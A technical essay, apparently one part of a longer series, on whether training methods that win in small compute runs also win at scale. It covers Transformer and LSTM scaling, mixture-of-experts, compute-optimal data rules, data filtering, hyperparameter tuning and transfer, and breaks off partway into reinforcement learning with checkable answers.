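Secret methods are harder to allow for. The leading companies run the largest experiments, which may have produced some of their unpublished methods. Barnett also leaves out everything after pretraining. Some indirect evidence suggests that secrecy hides less than one might think. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that several competitors released reasoning models within months of o1, OpenAI's first, in some cases using several times less training compute. But a capability is easier to reproduce once a rival has shown that it is possible.

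A count of methods also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) combined small experiments with extrapolation and published estimates to estimate how much the main changes contributed. They estimated that an LSTM would need about 3,360 times as much compute as 2023 methods to reach the same performance. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data for a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and the Transformer alone makes up 72 per cent.

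Weighting the methods by their contribution therefore strengthens the case that advances can be found with little compute. The largest gain came from one of the papers in Barnett's catalogue that used the least compute. A cap at GPT-2's compute would have ruled out Chinchilla's experiments, but these contributed much less. However, the case then depends heavily on a single invention, the Transformer. The factor of 352 also applies only at the compute levels of 2023, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated that factor from models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

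Past discoveries also reflect how much compute researchers had. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because their compute kept growing. If their compute had been fixed, they might have found methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

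## Do methods that win at small scale also win at large scale?

Developers usually choose between training methods by comparing them in small runs, which works only if the ranking stays the same at full size. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A method that loses in small runs can also win in large ones.

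### How a gain can change with compute

Researchers often describe a method's advantage as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the new method reaches a certain loss with 10^20 FLOP and the old one needs 3 × 10^20, the gain is 3. Most estimates of progress treat the gain as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues instead define it as a function of compute, so if the old method uses compute C, the new one gets the same result with C / gain(C).

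Suppose that the old method's loss above the floor is A × C^(−a) and the new method's is B × C^(−b). The two methods match when:

A × C^(−a) = B × (C / gain)^(−b)

Solving for the gain gives:

gain = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the new method's loss falls faster and the gain grows with compute. For example, if a/b is 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2, so 100,000 times more compute makes it ten times larger. A method whose gain changes with compute is scale-dependent.

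The table compares two hypothetical methods. The first has a constant gain of 2. The second's gain grows as C^0.2 but is only 0.5 at 10^20 FLOP, where it needs twice as much compute as the old method.

| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Constant gain | Growing gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 10^20 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10^22 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10^24 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 7.9 |

A team that tested both methods at 10^20 FLOP would discard the second, even though it overtakes the first at about 10^23 FLOP and is four times better at 10^26 FLOP.

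### LSTMs and Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether gains grow with scale by training LSTMs and Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. As training compute C increased, the LSTM's loss above its irreducible minimum fell as C^(−0.067) and the Transformer's as C^(−0.093). A Transformer therefore needs compute proportional to about C^0.72 to match an LSTM trained with compute C. The gain, measured as the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's, grows roughly as C^0.28.

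The Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, which the Transformer reached with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute that developers typically used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77. The figure of 29 also seems to involve some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP by the six-times rule, and the fitted LSTM curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only at nearly ten times that.

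Most later changes to the Transformer did not behave this way. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four improvements made since 2017, including a better way of encoding each token's position. Its loss fell almost as fast as the modern version's as compute increased, with an exponent of 0.089 instead of 0.093. They treat the difference as negligible, which is reasonable over the range they tested. But over a ten-million-fold increase in compute, it would double the modern version's efficiency gain.

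Gundlach and colleagues also found that gains from separate experiments cannot be multiplied to get the combined gain. Multiplying them predicted that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times more efficient than the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, but the measured figure was 7.9. Nearly all of the shortfall came from the four newer improvements, which were predicted to give a 3.55-fold gain together but gave only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it performs worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts were not designed for it. Likewise, removing a component from a modern network may do more harm than its absence did in the older design.

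The size of this effect depends on how it is measured. The 7.9 and 1.33 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Using individual training runs instead gives 5.9 and 2.7, so the four improvements still fall short of their predicted 3.55, but by much less.

### How far the historical totals can be trusted

The claim that two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed progress, on a logarithmic scale, depends on a much longer extrapolation. The 88 per cent figure is for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, while the largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 by the six-times rule. Epoch AI described a similar extrapolation in an earlier version of the paper as heroic.

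Over that distance, small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, their estimate of the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with a central estimate of 3,360. The central estimate has also changed between versions, and was 6,930 for the same period in a conference abstract. The share due to scale-dependent changes has changed less. It was close to 90 per cent in that abstract and 91 per cent in a summary by their research group, MIT FutureTech, of an earlier version that extrapolated to 2025.

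The estimate also depends on the choice of LSTM. The team used a single layer because two layers did worse at every size they tried, but a different LSTM might be best at much larger sizes. They found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and say more tuning could improve the LSTM's curve. If it did, the Transformer's gain would grow more slowly than they estimate.

The choice of baseline can even determine whether there appears to be any progress. Suppose a developer invents nothing new but trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. The models' efficiency gain over an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, while their gain over an ordinary Transformer, which is assumed to be constant at a factor of 2, doesn't rise.

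It is hard to tell from data on released models how much of past progress was scale-dependent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, assumes in its main analysis that new methods help equally at every level of compute. Testing that assumption would require comparing improvements at several fixed levels of compute, which the paper leaves to future work. Epoch AI suggests that better data may explain much of the progress instead. It points out that abilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by gains that appear only as compute grows.

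### Gains that shrank when the model doubled in size

Josephson's claim that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute draws on a study he co-wrote. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided methods into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. They then tested several methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each model for 50,000 steps.

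| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a stable range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding (represents the distance between tokens) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

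Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the experiment supports their classification, because the first three methods did not hurt at either size and the last two did better in the larger model. But the gains from layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which they class as compute-independent, shrank considerably when the model doubled in size, and the combined gain roughly halved. The reported gains for multi-query and sparse attention are below 1 at both sizes, which would mean neither method beat the ordinary network.

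The measurements are also noisy. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention, only faster, so its gain of 1.06 in the smaller model is probably chance. In the larger model, the gains for multi-query and sparse attention conflict with the losses in the same study. Multi-query attention reached a loss of 3.535 and sparse attention 3.418, while the baseline never got below 3.542. Both must therefore have matched the baseline's final loss by the end of training, so by the study's definition their gains should be at least 1. Sparse attention seems to have helped the larger model, but the difference for multi-query attention is too small to mean much.

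This is weak evidence about which methods depend on scale, especially since the team did not test mixture-of-experts. But it does show that a gain measured at one size can poorly predict the gain at twice that size.

### Mixture-of-experts

Researchers first concluded that the advantage of mixture-of-experts shrinks with scale, and later that it grows. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained 168 models, some with up to 512 experts. Adding experts helped at every size tested, but it helped larger networks less. By extending this trend, the team calculated that experts would stop helping at 937 billion active parameters with the best of three ways of assigning tokens to experts, and at about 85 billion with the other two.

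Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens of text, and warned that the limits depended on this figure and would probably rise with more data. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the amount of text and the size of the experts, and found instead that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with scale. By their estimate, an ordinary Transformer needs 20 times as much compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP. Beyond 10^25 FLOP, it would need more than 40 times as much.

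The fixed amount of text explains the disagreement. Mixture-of-experts models need longer training before they outperform ordinary ones. If models keep growing while the amount of text stays the same, all of them eventually get too little training, which harms the performance of ordinary ones less. A developer who trains larger models on more data avoids this problem.

The correction came from smaller models. Clark and colleagues trained networks with up to 200 billion parameters in total, while Krajewski and colleagues trained none larger than 3.7 billion. The Krajewski study was better designed for the question, although its estimate for 10^25 FLOP is a very long extrapolation from runs of around 10^20 FLOP or less.

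*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a shorter extrapolation. It compared designs in runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and fitted a formula for the gain in compute efficiency from mixture-of-experts. For a design that uses about 3 per cent of its experts on each token, the formula predicted a gain of over 7 times at 10^22 FLOP. To check this, the team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters, both on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. By the six-times rule, the two runs took roughly 5 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^22 FLOP, so even this check was small by today's standard.

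| Study | Gain over an ordinary Transformer | Change with more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Depends on size and number of experts | Shrinks when the amount of text is fixed |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 at 10^20 FLOP, over 40 beyond 10^25 | Grows |
| Tian and colleagues | Over 7 at 10^22 FLOP | Grows |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2, from earlier publications | Assumed constant |

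The gain grows with scale in all the more recent experiments, but its size differs between them. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law rather than its exponents, in which case the gain would stay nearly fixed. All these figures include only arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model also needs memory for all its experts, including those it isn't using on a given token.

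Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the constant gain of 2 in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction is probably too low. Replacing it with a scale-dependent gain of 7 would raise their total to about 12,000 and the scale-dependent share from 88 to about 97 per cent. However, Gundlach and colleagues regard the newer mixture-of-experts designs as outside the period they studied, which ended in 2023.

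### A rule that worked only for small runs

The 2020 scaling law from Kaplan's team gave developers the wrong division of compute between parameters and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute this mistake would waste at each budget, assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is correct. The table applies their calculation to several budgets. The gain is how many times more compute the 2020 rule needs than the best division.

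| Compute under the 2020 rule (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter under the 2020 rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 190 | 1.5 |
| 10^19 | 23 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 10^23 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 10^26 | 0.01 | 130 |

At 10^19 FLOP, the 2020 rule gives close to Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, so following it does almost no harm. At 10^26 FLOP, it gives about 34 trillion parameters and fewer than 500 billion tokens, or one token for every 70 parameters. Comparing the two rules at 10^19 FLOP would not have shown how large the mistake becomes at 10^26.

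Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the error on the learning-rate schedule, and later researchers traced it to two other features of the small runs. First, the warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises from near zero, had a fixed length, so it took up too much of the shorter runs. Second, the parameter counts left out embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. These are a tiny share of a large model but can be a big share of a small one. In the largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained, for example, they make up about 13 million of the 29 million parameters.

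The mistake probably did less harm than the table implies, because developers did not follow the rule exactly. For GPT-3's compute, the rule gives about 500 billion parameters, but OpenAI used 175 billion. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which recipe many developers followed, so their estimate of how much the field gained from the correction is uncertain.

### Data filters that stop helping

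Developers usually filter spam, repetition and other poor material out of web text before training on it. This clearly helps in small runs. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether it still helps when compute is plentiful. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The mildest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest about 2 per cent. They then trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, often passing over the same text many times.

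The unfiltered text gave the highest loss of the six versions with little compute but the lowest with the most compute, even though the team measured loss on cleaner text. This reversal required a large enough model. With the smallest models, unfiltered text seemed unable to beat most of the filtered versions, no matter how long the training.

One reason is that filtering leaves less text, so a long run has to repeat it more often, and each further pass teaches the model less. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) found the same reversal in models trained on captioned images. Unfiltered data worked better once the model had seen each filtered example about 32 times.

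Bad text also does less harm to larger models. Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words shuffled to the training data. These made a 15-million-parameter model worse, but most mixtures eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model. A shuffled document can still show which words tend to occur together, and the larger model may be able to learn this without getting worse at predicting ordinary text.

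Current frontier runs are far too small for unfiltered text to win. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. With larger samples, unfiltered text needed a larger model or more passes to win. For a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered text would need about 10^30 FLOP to win, roughly a thousand times the highest estimate for GPT-6 Astra. By the six-times rule, a run of that size making four passes over the text would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The 10^30 estimate is very rough because such a model is far larger than any they tested. They expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited.

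Shrinking the supply of text along with everything else made the reversal visible in small models. With all of Common Crawl available, a small run would never have needed to repeat filtered text, and filtering would have looked like a permanent improvement.

### Can small runs reveal how a gain will change?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would make the best methods harder to discover, because a scale-dependent method can look modest in small runs. Their own results partly undercut this. Using models with fewer than 30 million parameters, they found that the Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's, and their final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017. The Transformer was also clearly ahead at the smallest sizes they compared, so a team with little compute would have had good reason to keep it. Speech provides a clearer example of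 a method that does worse at first. Sanderson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of acoustic models by Droppo and Elibol as evidence that LSTMs are more efficient than Transformers at small scales.

A small gain matters less if researchers can measure how it changes with scale. The second invented method in the first table loses at both 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, but its gain rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Continuing that trend to 10^26 FLOP gives a gain of about 8. If each measurement could be off by 10 per cent, the forecast would range from about 4 to 16. This range is too wide to predict the gain accurately, but it is easily good enough to justify a larger test.

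Tom Davidson, who researches how AI might speed up its own development, makes a similar objection to Josephson, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer runs are near the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. He accepts that such experiments are probably large enough to identify promising scale-dependent methods without constant frontier runs. A hundred H100s at full speed perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a month, above the 10^23 threshold for a small-scale experiment, while a few dozen would stay below it. The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear, although many university groups cannot afford even a few dozen H100s.

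Extrapolating a gain works only if it keeps changing in the same way. Between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, the gain from replacing the 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and data shrinks from a factor of 1.5 to almost exactly 1, so a team that extended that trend would have expected the better rule to become useless or harmful. Measuring the effects of parameters and data separately is much more informative, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues could find a better rule in runs of at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP. In the mixture-of-experts case, researchers also had to vary the right quantity, the amount of training text, before the trend went in the right direction.

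Measuring a trend also takes several runs for each idea, and researchers may drop an idea after one disappointing result. Larger runs can make a scale-dependent method easier to recognise. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026. Even a badly built Transformer would beat a well-tuned LSTM by a wide margin at today's budgets. In a small run, the advantage would be much narrower, and a poorly chosen learning rate could hide it.

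## How much can a carefully designed small experiment show?

Badly chosen hyperparameters may be the main reason small experiments have a reputation for misleading people. Lourie and colleagues, a team at Meta and New York University, argue that small models are far more sensitive to hyperparameters than large ones, and that most researchers try too few combinations to find good ones. The resulting noise hides trends that better tuning would reveal. In October 2026 the team reported a test of this idea on models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on a single chip.

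### What more tuning reveals

The team trained transformers of seven sizes, each about twice as big as the one before. For each run, they picked values for seven hyperparameters at random from wide ranges. The learning rate, for example, ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, and the batch size, the number of passages a model processes between adjustments, from 64 to 4,096. They tried 867 combinations on the smallest model but only 64 on the largest. They then fitted a scaling law to the best results from the four sizes up to 34 million parameters, used the next two sizes to refine their method, and tested the law on the largest.

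By repeating the fit with fewer combinations at each size, they could see how much tuning it takes for a law to appear.

| Combinations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | A clear law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

A scaling law holds only for the lowest loss that a model of each size can reach. The best of four random runs may be far above that loss, by an amount that varies with model size, so no curve fits the points. Other choices mattered less. All six ways of counting parameters that the team tried gave a reasonable law, although researchers have long argued about which parameters to count. Lowering the learning rate towards zero at the end of training cut the law's squared error on the largest model by 98 per cent, but a rough law was visible without it.

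Tuning also gets easier as models grow. The team measured loss in bits per character, which doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. The share of random combinations that came within 0.1 of the best loss rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28 per cent chance of including such a combination at the smaller size and a 73 per cent chance at the larger.

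Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many hyperparameters effectively matter near the best settings, and found that the number fell to about one as models grew. If γ of them matter, the expected gap between the best run and the best possible loss shrinks as:

gap ∝ (number of runs)^(−2/γ)

In a worked example that ignores random differences between runs, 100 runs with two effective hyperparameters get as close to the optimum as 858 runs with three or about 14 runs with one.

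These results somewhat overstate how well large models tolerate poorly chosen hyperparameters. A gap of 0.1 is a loose standard, since the fitted law typically predicted the largest model's loss to within 0.005. The same gap also takes more compute to close in a larger model. Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, lowering the loss per token by 0.1 takes about twice as much compute for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, but nearly 30 times as much for Chinchilla. Developers still have good reason to choose the hyperparameters of a large run carefully.

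### Where to put the normalisation layers

As a case study, the team chose a question about network design that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and each sub-layer adds its own result to that list. Normalisation rescales the numbers to keep them in a stable range. A designer can rescale the running total itself, which is called post-norm, or only the copy that each sub-layer reads, which is called pre-norm:

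post-norm: new x = Norm(x + F(x))

pre-norm: new x = x + F(Norm(x))

Here x is the running list and F is the sub-layer's calculation.

The original 2017 Transformer used post-norm, which made training delicate. In 2018, Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli switched to pre-norm to make training more stable. A 2019 comparison favoured pre-norm in most settings, but found post-norm better for translation when there was plenty of training text. The argument largely ended in 2020, when Ruibin Xiong and colleagues showed mathematically that, at the start of training, pre-norm improves the correction signal that travels back from the output and determines how each parameter should change.

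Post-norm's problem is easy to miss in shallow models. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) estimates that, at the start of training, post-norm weakens the signal passing back along the running total by a factor of about √2 at every sub-layer. By that estimate, the signal shrinks about 4,000-fold over the 24 sub-layers of a 12-layer transformer, and about 280-trillion-fold over the 96 sub-layers of a 48-layer one. Deep models are usually large and expensive, but Lourie and colleagues picked the number of layers at random, from 2 to 48, so their small models could be deep and narrow.

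The table shows the number of runs and the compute they required. Because the training text grew along with the model, compute grew with the square of model size.

| Parameters | Runs for the price of one with 1 billion parameters | Pre-norm runs | Post-norm runs | Cost, in billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 65,536 | 128 | 511 | 0.01 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 128 | 512 | 0.6 |
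| 134 million | 64 | 128 | 128 | 4 |

By the six-times rule, the whole study took on the order of 10^21 FLOP, compared with 10^26 for a frontier run. Before comparing the two designs, the team ran four checks:

1. Had they tuned enough? Near the best settings, loss should rise like the sides of a bowl, which gives the results of a random search a characteristic distribution. At the end of training with 134 million parameters, the team could fit this distribution to the best half of the pre-norm runs, but only to the best tenth of the post-norm runs.
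2. Would tuning get easier in larger models? It clearly did for pre-norm. Post-norm improved only slightly, and many of its runs still ended up at the same poor loss.
3. Did equal loss still mean equal ability? On several simple tests, both designs followed the same trend.
4. Did a scaling law fitted to the two smaller sizes predict the results at 134 million parameters? It did so very well for pre-norm and reasonably well for post-norm, which probably needed even more tuning.

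Pre-norm made better use of compute over the range the team tested. Beyond that range, pre-norm is predicted to stay ahead if both designs' scaling laws are assumed to have the same floor, but if the floors can differ, the fitted curves cross and post-norm eventually does better. The team chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where they had data.

This matches the field's conclusion, but the team knew that conclusion in advance. Someone who didn't know it might have taken the crossing curves as a reason to keep post-norm for large models. An experiment on an open question would test the approach more convincingly.

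Newer designs have reopened the question. Chen and Wei kept post-norm but multiplied x by the number of sub-layers before adding each new result. By their formula, a signal then keeps 99.5 per cent of its strength after passing back through 100 sub-layers. They trained networks with 64 to 1,024 sub-layers, and this design beat pre-norm at every depth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that Google's open models Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise both before and after each sub-layer. Chen and Wei found their design by working out on paper how the signal fades. Even a careful comparison of pre-norm with post-norm would not have produced either their design or Google's.

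### Testing many changes without retuning

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 proposed changes to the Transformer at larger sizes. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each change and compared its average score on 12 benchmarks with that of an unmodified model. After allowing for the number of comparisons, only two changes were clearly better and five were clearly worse.

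They then tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Seven that had scored above the unmodified model at the smaller size did so again, by at least four times the usual variation between random seeds, and two bad ones remained bad. But the ranking of the seven changed. The best at 1.2 billion parameters came sixth at 3 billion, and the best at 3 billion had been seventh. The small runs were useful for eliminating bad ideas, but they were a poor way to choose among good ones. By contrast, *OmniOpt* (2026) compared optimisers, the procedures that turn errors into parameter adjustments, and found that one called SOAP kept its advantage across different network designs and sizes.

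The other three changes made training break down at 3 billion parameters. One was HybridNorm, which uses pre-norm for attention and post-norm for the other sub-layers. It had been clearly better at 1.2 billion parameters, but at 3 billion it failed with all three random seeds. *SpanNorm* (2026) reports that HybridNorm also failed in a 128-layer model with 6.5 billion parameters. The likely cause is depth, so testing small but deep models might have revealed the problem earlier.

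To keep the comparison fair, Zhao, Lu and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every change. By Lourie and colleagues' reasoning, this is a weakness, because settings that suit the unmodified model may not suit the modified one. The Tencent team behind the 19 tests accepts that retuning might make the failed designs trainable. Their study therefore shows how often a change works without retuning, a stricter test than whether it works at all.

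One result is harder to reconcile with the small-scale approach. Replacing the standard attention formula with one based on the sigmoid function raised loss by only 2.4 per cent but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points, even though the training data was the same. Researchers who judged this change by loss alone would have badly underestimated the damage. The third of the four checks could catch such a case if the small models score well enough on the benchmarks to show a difference. The mismatch appeared only with some changes to attention. When changes to other parts of the network did harm, loss rose enough to indicate it.

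### Carrying settings to a larger model

After choosing a method in small runs, a developer still needs hyperparameters for the large run. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, including Pachocki, offered a solution in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They showed that in the usual set-up, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider. In a simple image-recognition network, widening the layers from 256 to 8,192 units changed the best learning rate by about a factor of ten.

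The reason is that each unit in a wide layer adds up many inputs. With n inputs and random starting weights, the contributions partly cancel, so the total grows only as √n. Training then pushes the weights in a consistent direction, so their effects add up instead of cancelling:

change in the total ≈ n × learning rate

A learning rate that suits a narrow network can therefore make a wide one unstable. Maximal update parametrisation (µP) addresses this by dividing the learning rate of these weights by n when the developer uses Adam, a standard optimiser. It leaves the embedding layer's learning rate unchanged because that layer has no long sum to compute. It also changes the starting size of the output weights and the scaling inside attention. The developer still chooses one base learning rate, but its best value stays roughly the same at every width.

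Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion parameters. The larger model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining. The mathematics behind µP implies that the best settings eventually stop changing as a network widens, but not how wide the network must be. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) describes the reasons for µP's practical success as still poorly understood.

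µP was derived for changes in width. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, extended it to depth by dividing each layer's contribution by the number of layers. The best learning rate then held steady from 2 to 128 layers. In models with 1.9 billion parameters, their method saved about 12 per cent of the compute at the best ratio of width to depth, and 34 per cent in a 179-layer model.

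Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple added rules for batch size and training length in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025). One rule is to double the learning rate when the batch size quadruples. They tuned hyperparameters separately for 13 kinds of component in a model with 50 million parameters, then copied the settings to a run with about 600 times as much compute. Compared with a single shared set of hyperparameters, the separate settings sped up training by a factor of 2.3 in the small model and 1.32 in the large run. The benefit shrank, as one would expect if larger models are less sensitive to these settings.

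Researchers disagree about which part of µP makes learning rates carry over from small models to large ones. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested all 16 combinations of the four changes µP makes and found that nearly all the benefit came from giving the embedding layer a higher learning rate. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) points to weight decay instead. Standard software multiplies the strength of weight decay by the learning rate, so µP's lower learning rates weaken weight decay in wide models. In longer runs, learning rates carried over well only when the researchers kept weight decay independent of the learning rate.

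A simpler option is to fit a formula for the best learning rate to small runs and extrapolate it. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this with models of up to 3 billion parameters:

learning rate = 38.46 × parameters^(−0.222) × tokens^(−0.351)

The best learning rate falls by 40 per cent with ten times more parameters and by 55 per cent with ten times more tokens. The team tested the formula on mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. Both scored better on exam benchmarks than models whose settings came from an extended version of µP. Unlike in the Apple results, giving different components their own learning rates brought no significant benefit, but the Apple team tuned more kinds of hyperparameter. The 12-billion-parameter model uses 1.3 billion parameters on each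 token, so training it took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, far below frontier scale.

Lourie and colleagues suggest that many of these methods work reasonably well because larger models are less sensitive to their settings, so an approximate answer is good enough. Their own attempts to model how the best settings change with scale did not consistently succeed.

### How far a trend can be extended

Sampling error limits what even a well-tuned small experiment can show. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The curves were similar near the data but diverged far beyond it, mainly because their estimates of the loss floor differed widely. They therefore warn against choosing a method only because it has the lowest extrapolated loss.

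Suppose the floor is known exactly, but the measured loss above it is 1 per cent too high at 34 million parameters. By their formula for how errors spread, the forecast will then be about 2 per cent too high at a billion parameters and about 5 per cent too high at a trillion. Errors of that size would be tolerable for many purposes. An unknown floor is a bigger problem, because a frontier model's loss is already close to it. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a run of 10^26 FLOP ends only 0.11 above the floor, so an error of 0.05 in the floor would be nearly half of that gap.

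The team also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model sizes. In their example, most runs use the smallest model, since those runs need very little compute, while most of the compute goes to a few runs of the largest. They have not yet tested this plan in an experiment.

### Changing the training text

Lourie and colleagues restrict their approach to changes in the model, because equal loss no longer implies equal ability once the training data changes. Even the ranking of data choices by loss can change with a small increase in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how often to repeat a limited supply of text. With text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 in a model with 35 million parameters, but at 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.139 lower with 24 repetitions.

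Poor tuning also causes some of the trouble here. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of selecting and cleaning training text. Data teams usually compare versions of a dataset by training a small model on each with identical hyperparameters, but the developers of the final model tune its hyperparameters for the chosen version. In one comparison, slightly increasing the small model's learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of the same dataset.

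Their remedy is to train the small models with a very low learning rate. Each adjustment is then so small that its effect depends almost entirely on whether the text pushes the model in a helpful direction. Larger adjustments can overshoot, by an amount that differs between datasets. With a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of the usual 0.0003, the rankings from a 125-million-parameter model closely matched those from carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models (rank correlation above 0.95). The rankings used loss on a fixed collection of text called the Pile, so a team building a model for another purpose would first have to find text that represents that purpose.

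## Does reinforcement learning produce new skills only in large models?

Most methods for tuning and extrapolating from small runs were developed for pretraining, where even a tiny model learns something from every token. Reinforcement learning gives a model feedback only on its own attempts, so a model that never succeeds has no successes to learn from. Forethought judges that reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning has probably produced the largest leap in AI performance of the past few years. If it works only in large models, researchers who had only small ones would have missed that leap.

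### Learning from checkable answers

This kind of training uses questions whose answers a program can mark. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same question, often 16. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A program marks each attempt, giving 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program compares each mark with the average for the group.
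4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sets the direction and strength of each adjustment by a number called the advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If only one of 16 attempts is right, that attempt gets an advantage of about 3.9, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

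The table shows how often a model gets at least one success to learn from.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 16 attempts | Attempts needed per success, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 100 |
| 5% | 56% | 20 |
| 20% | 97% | 5 |

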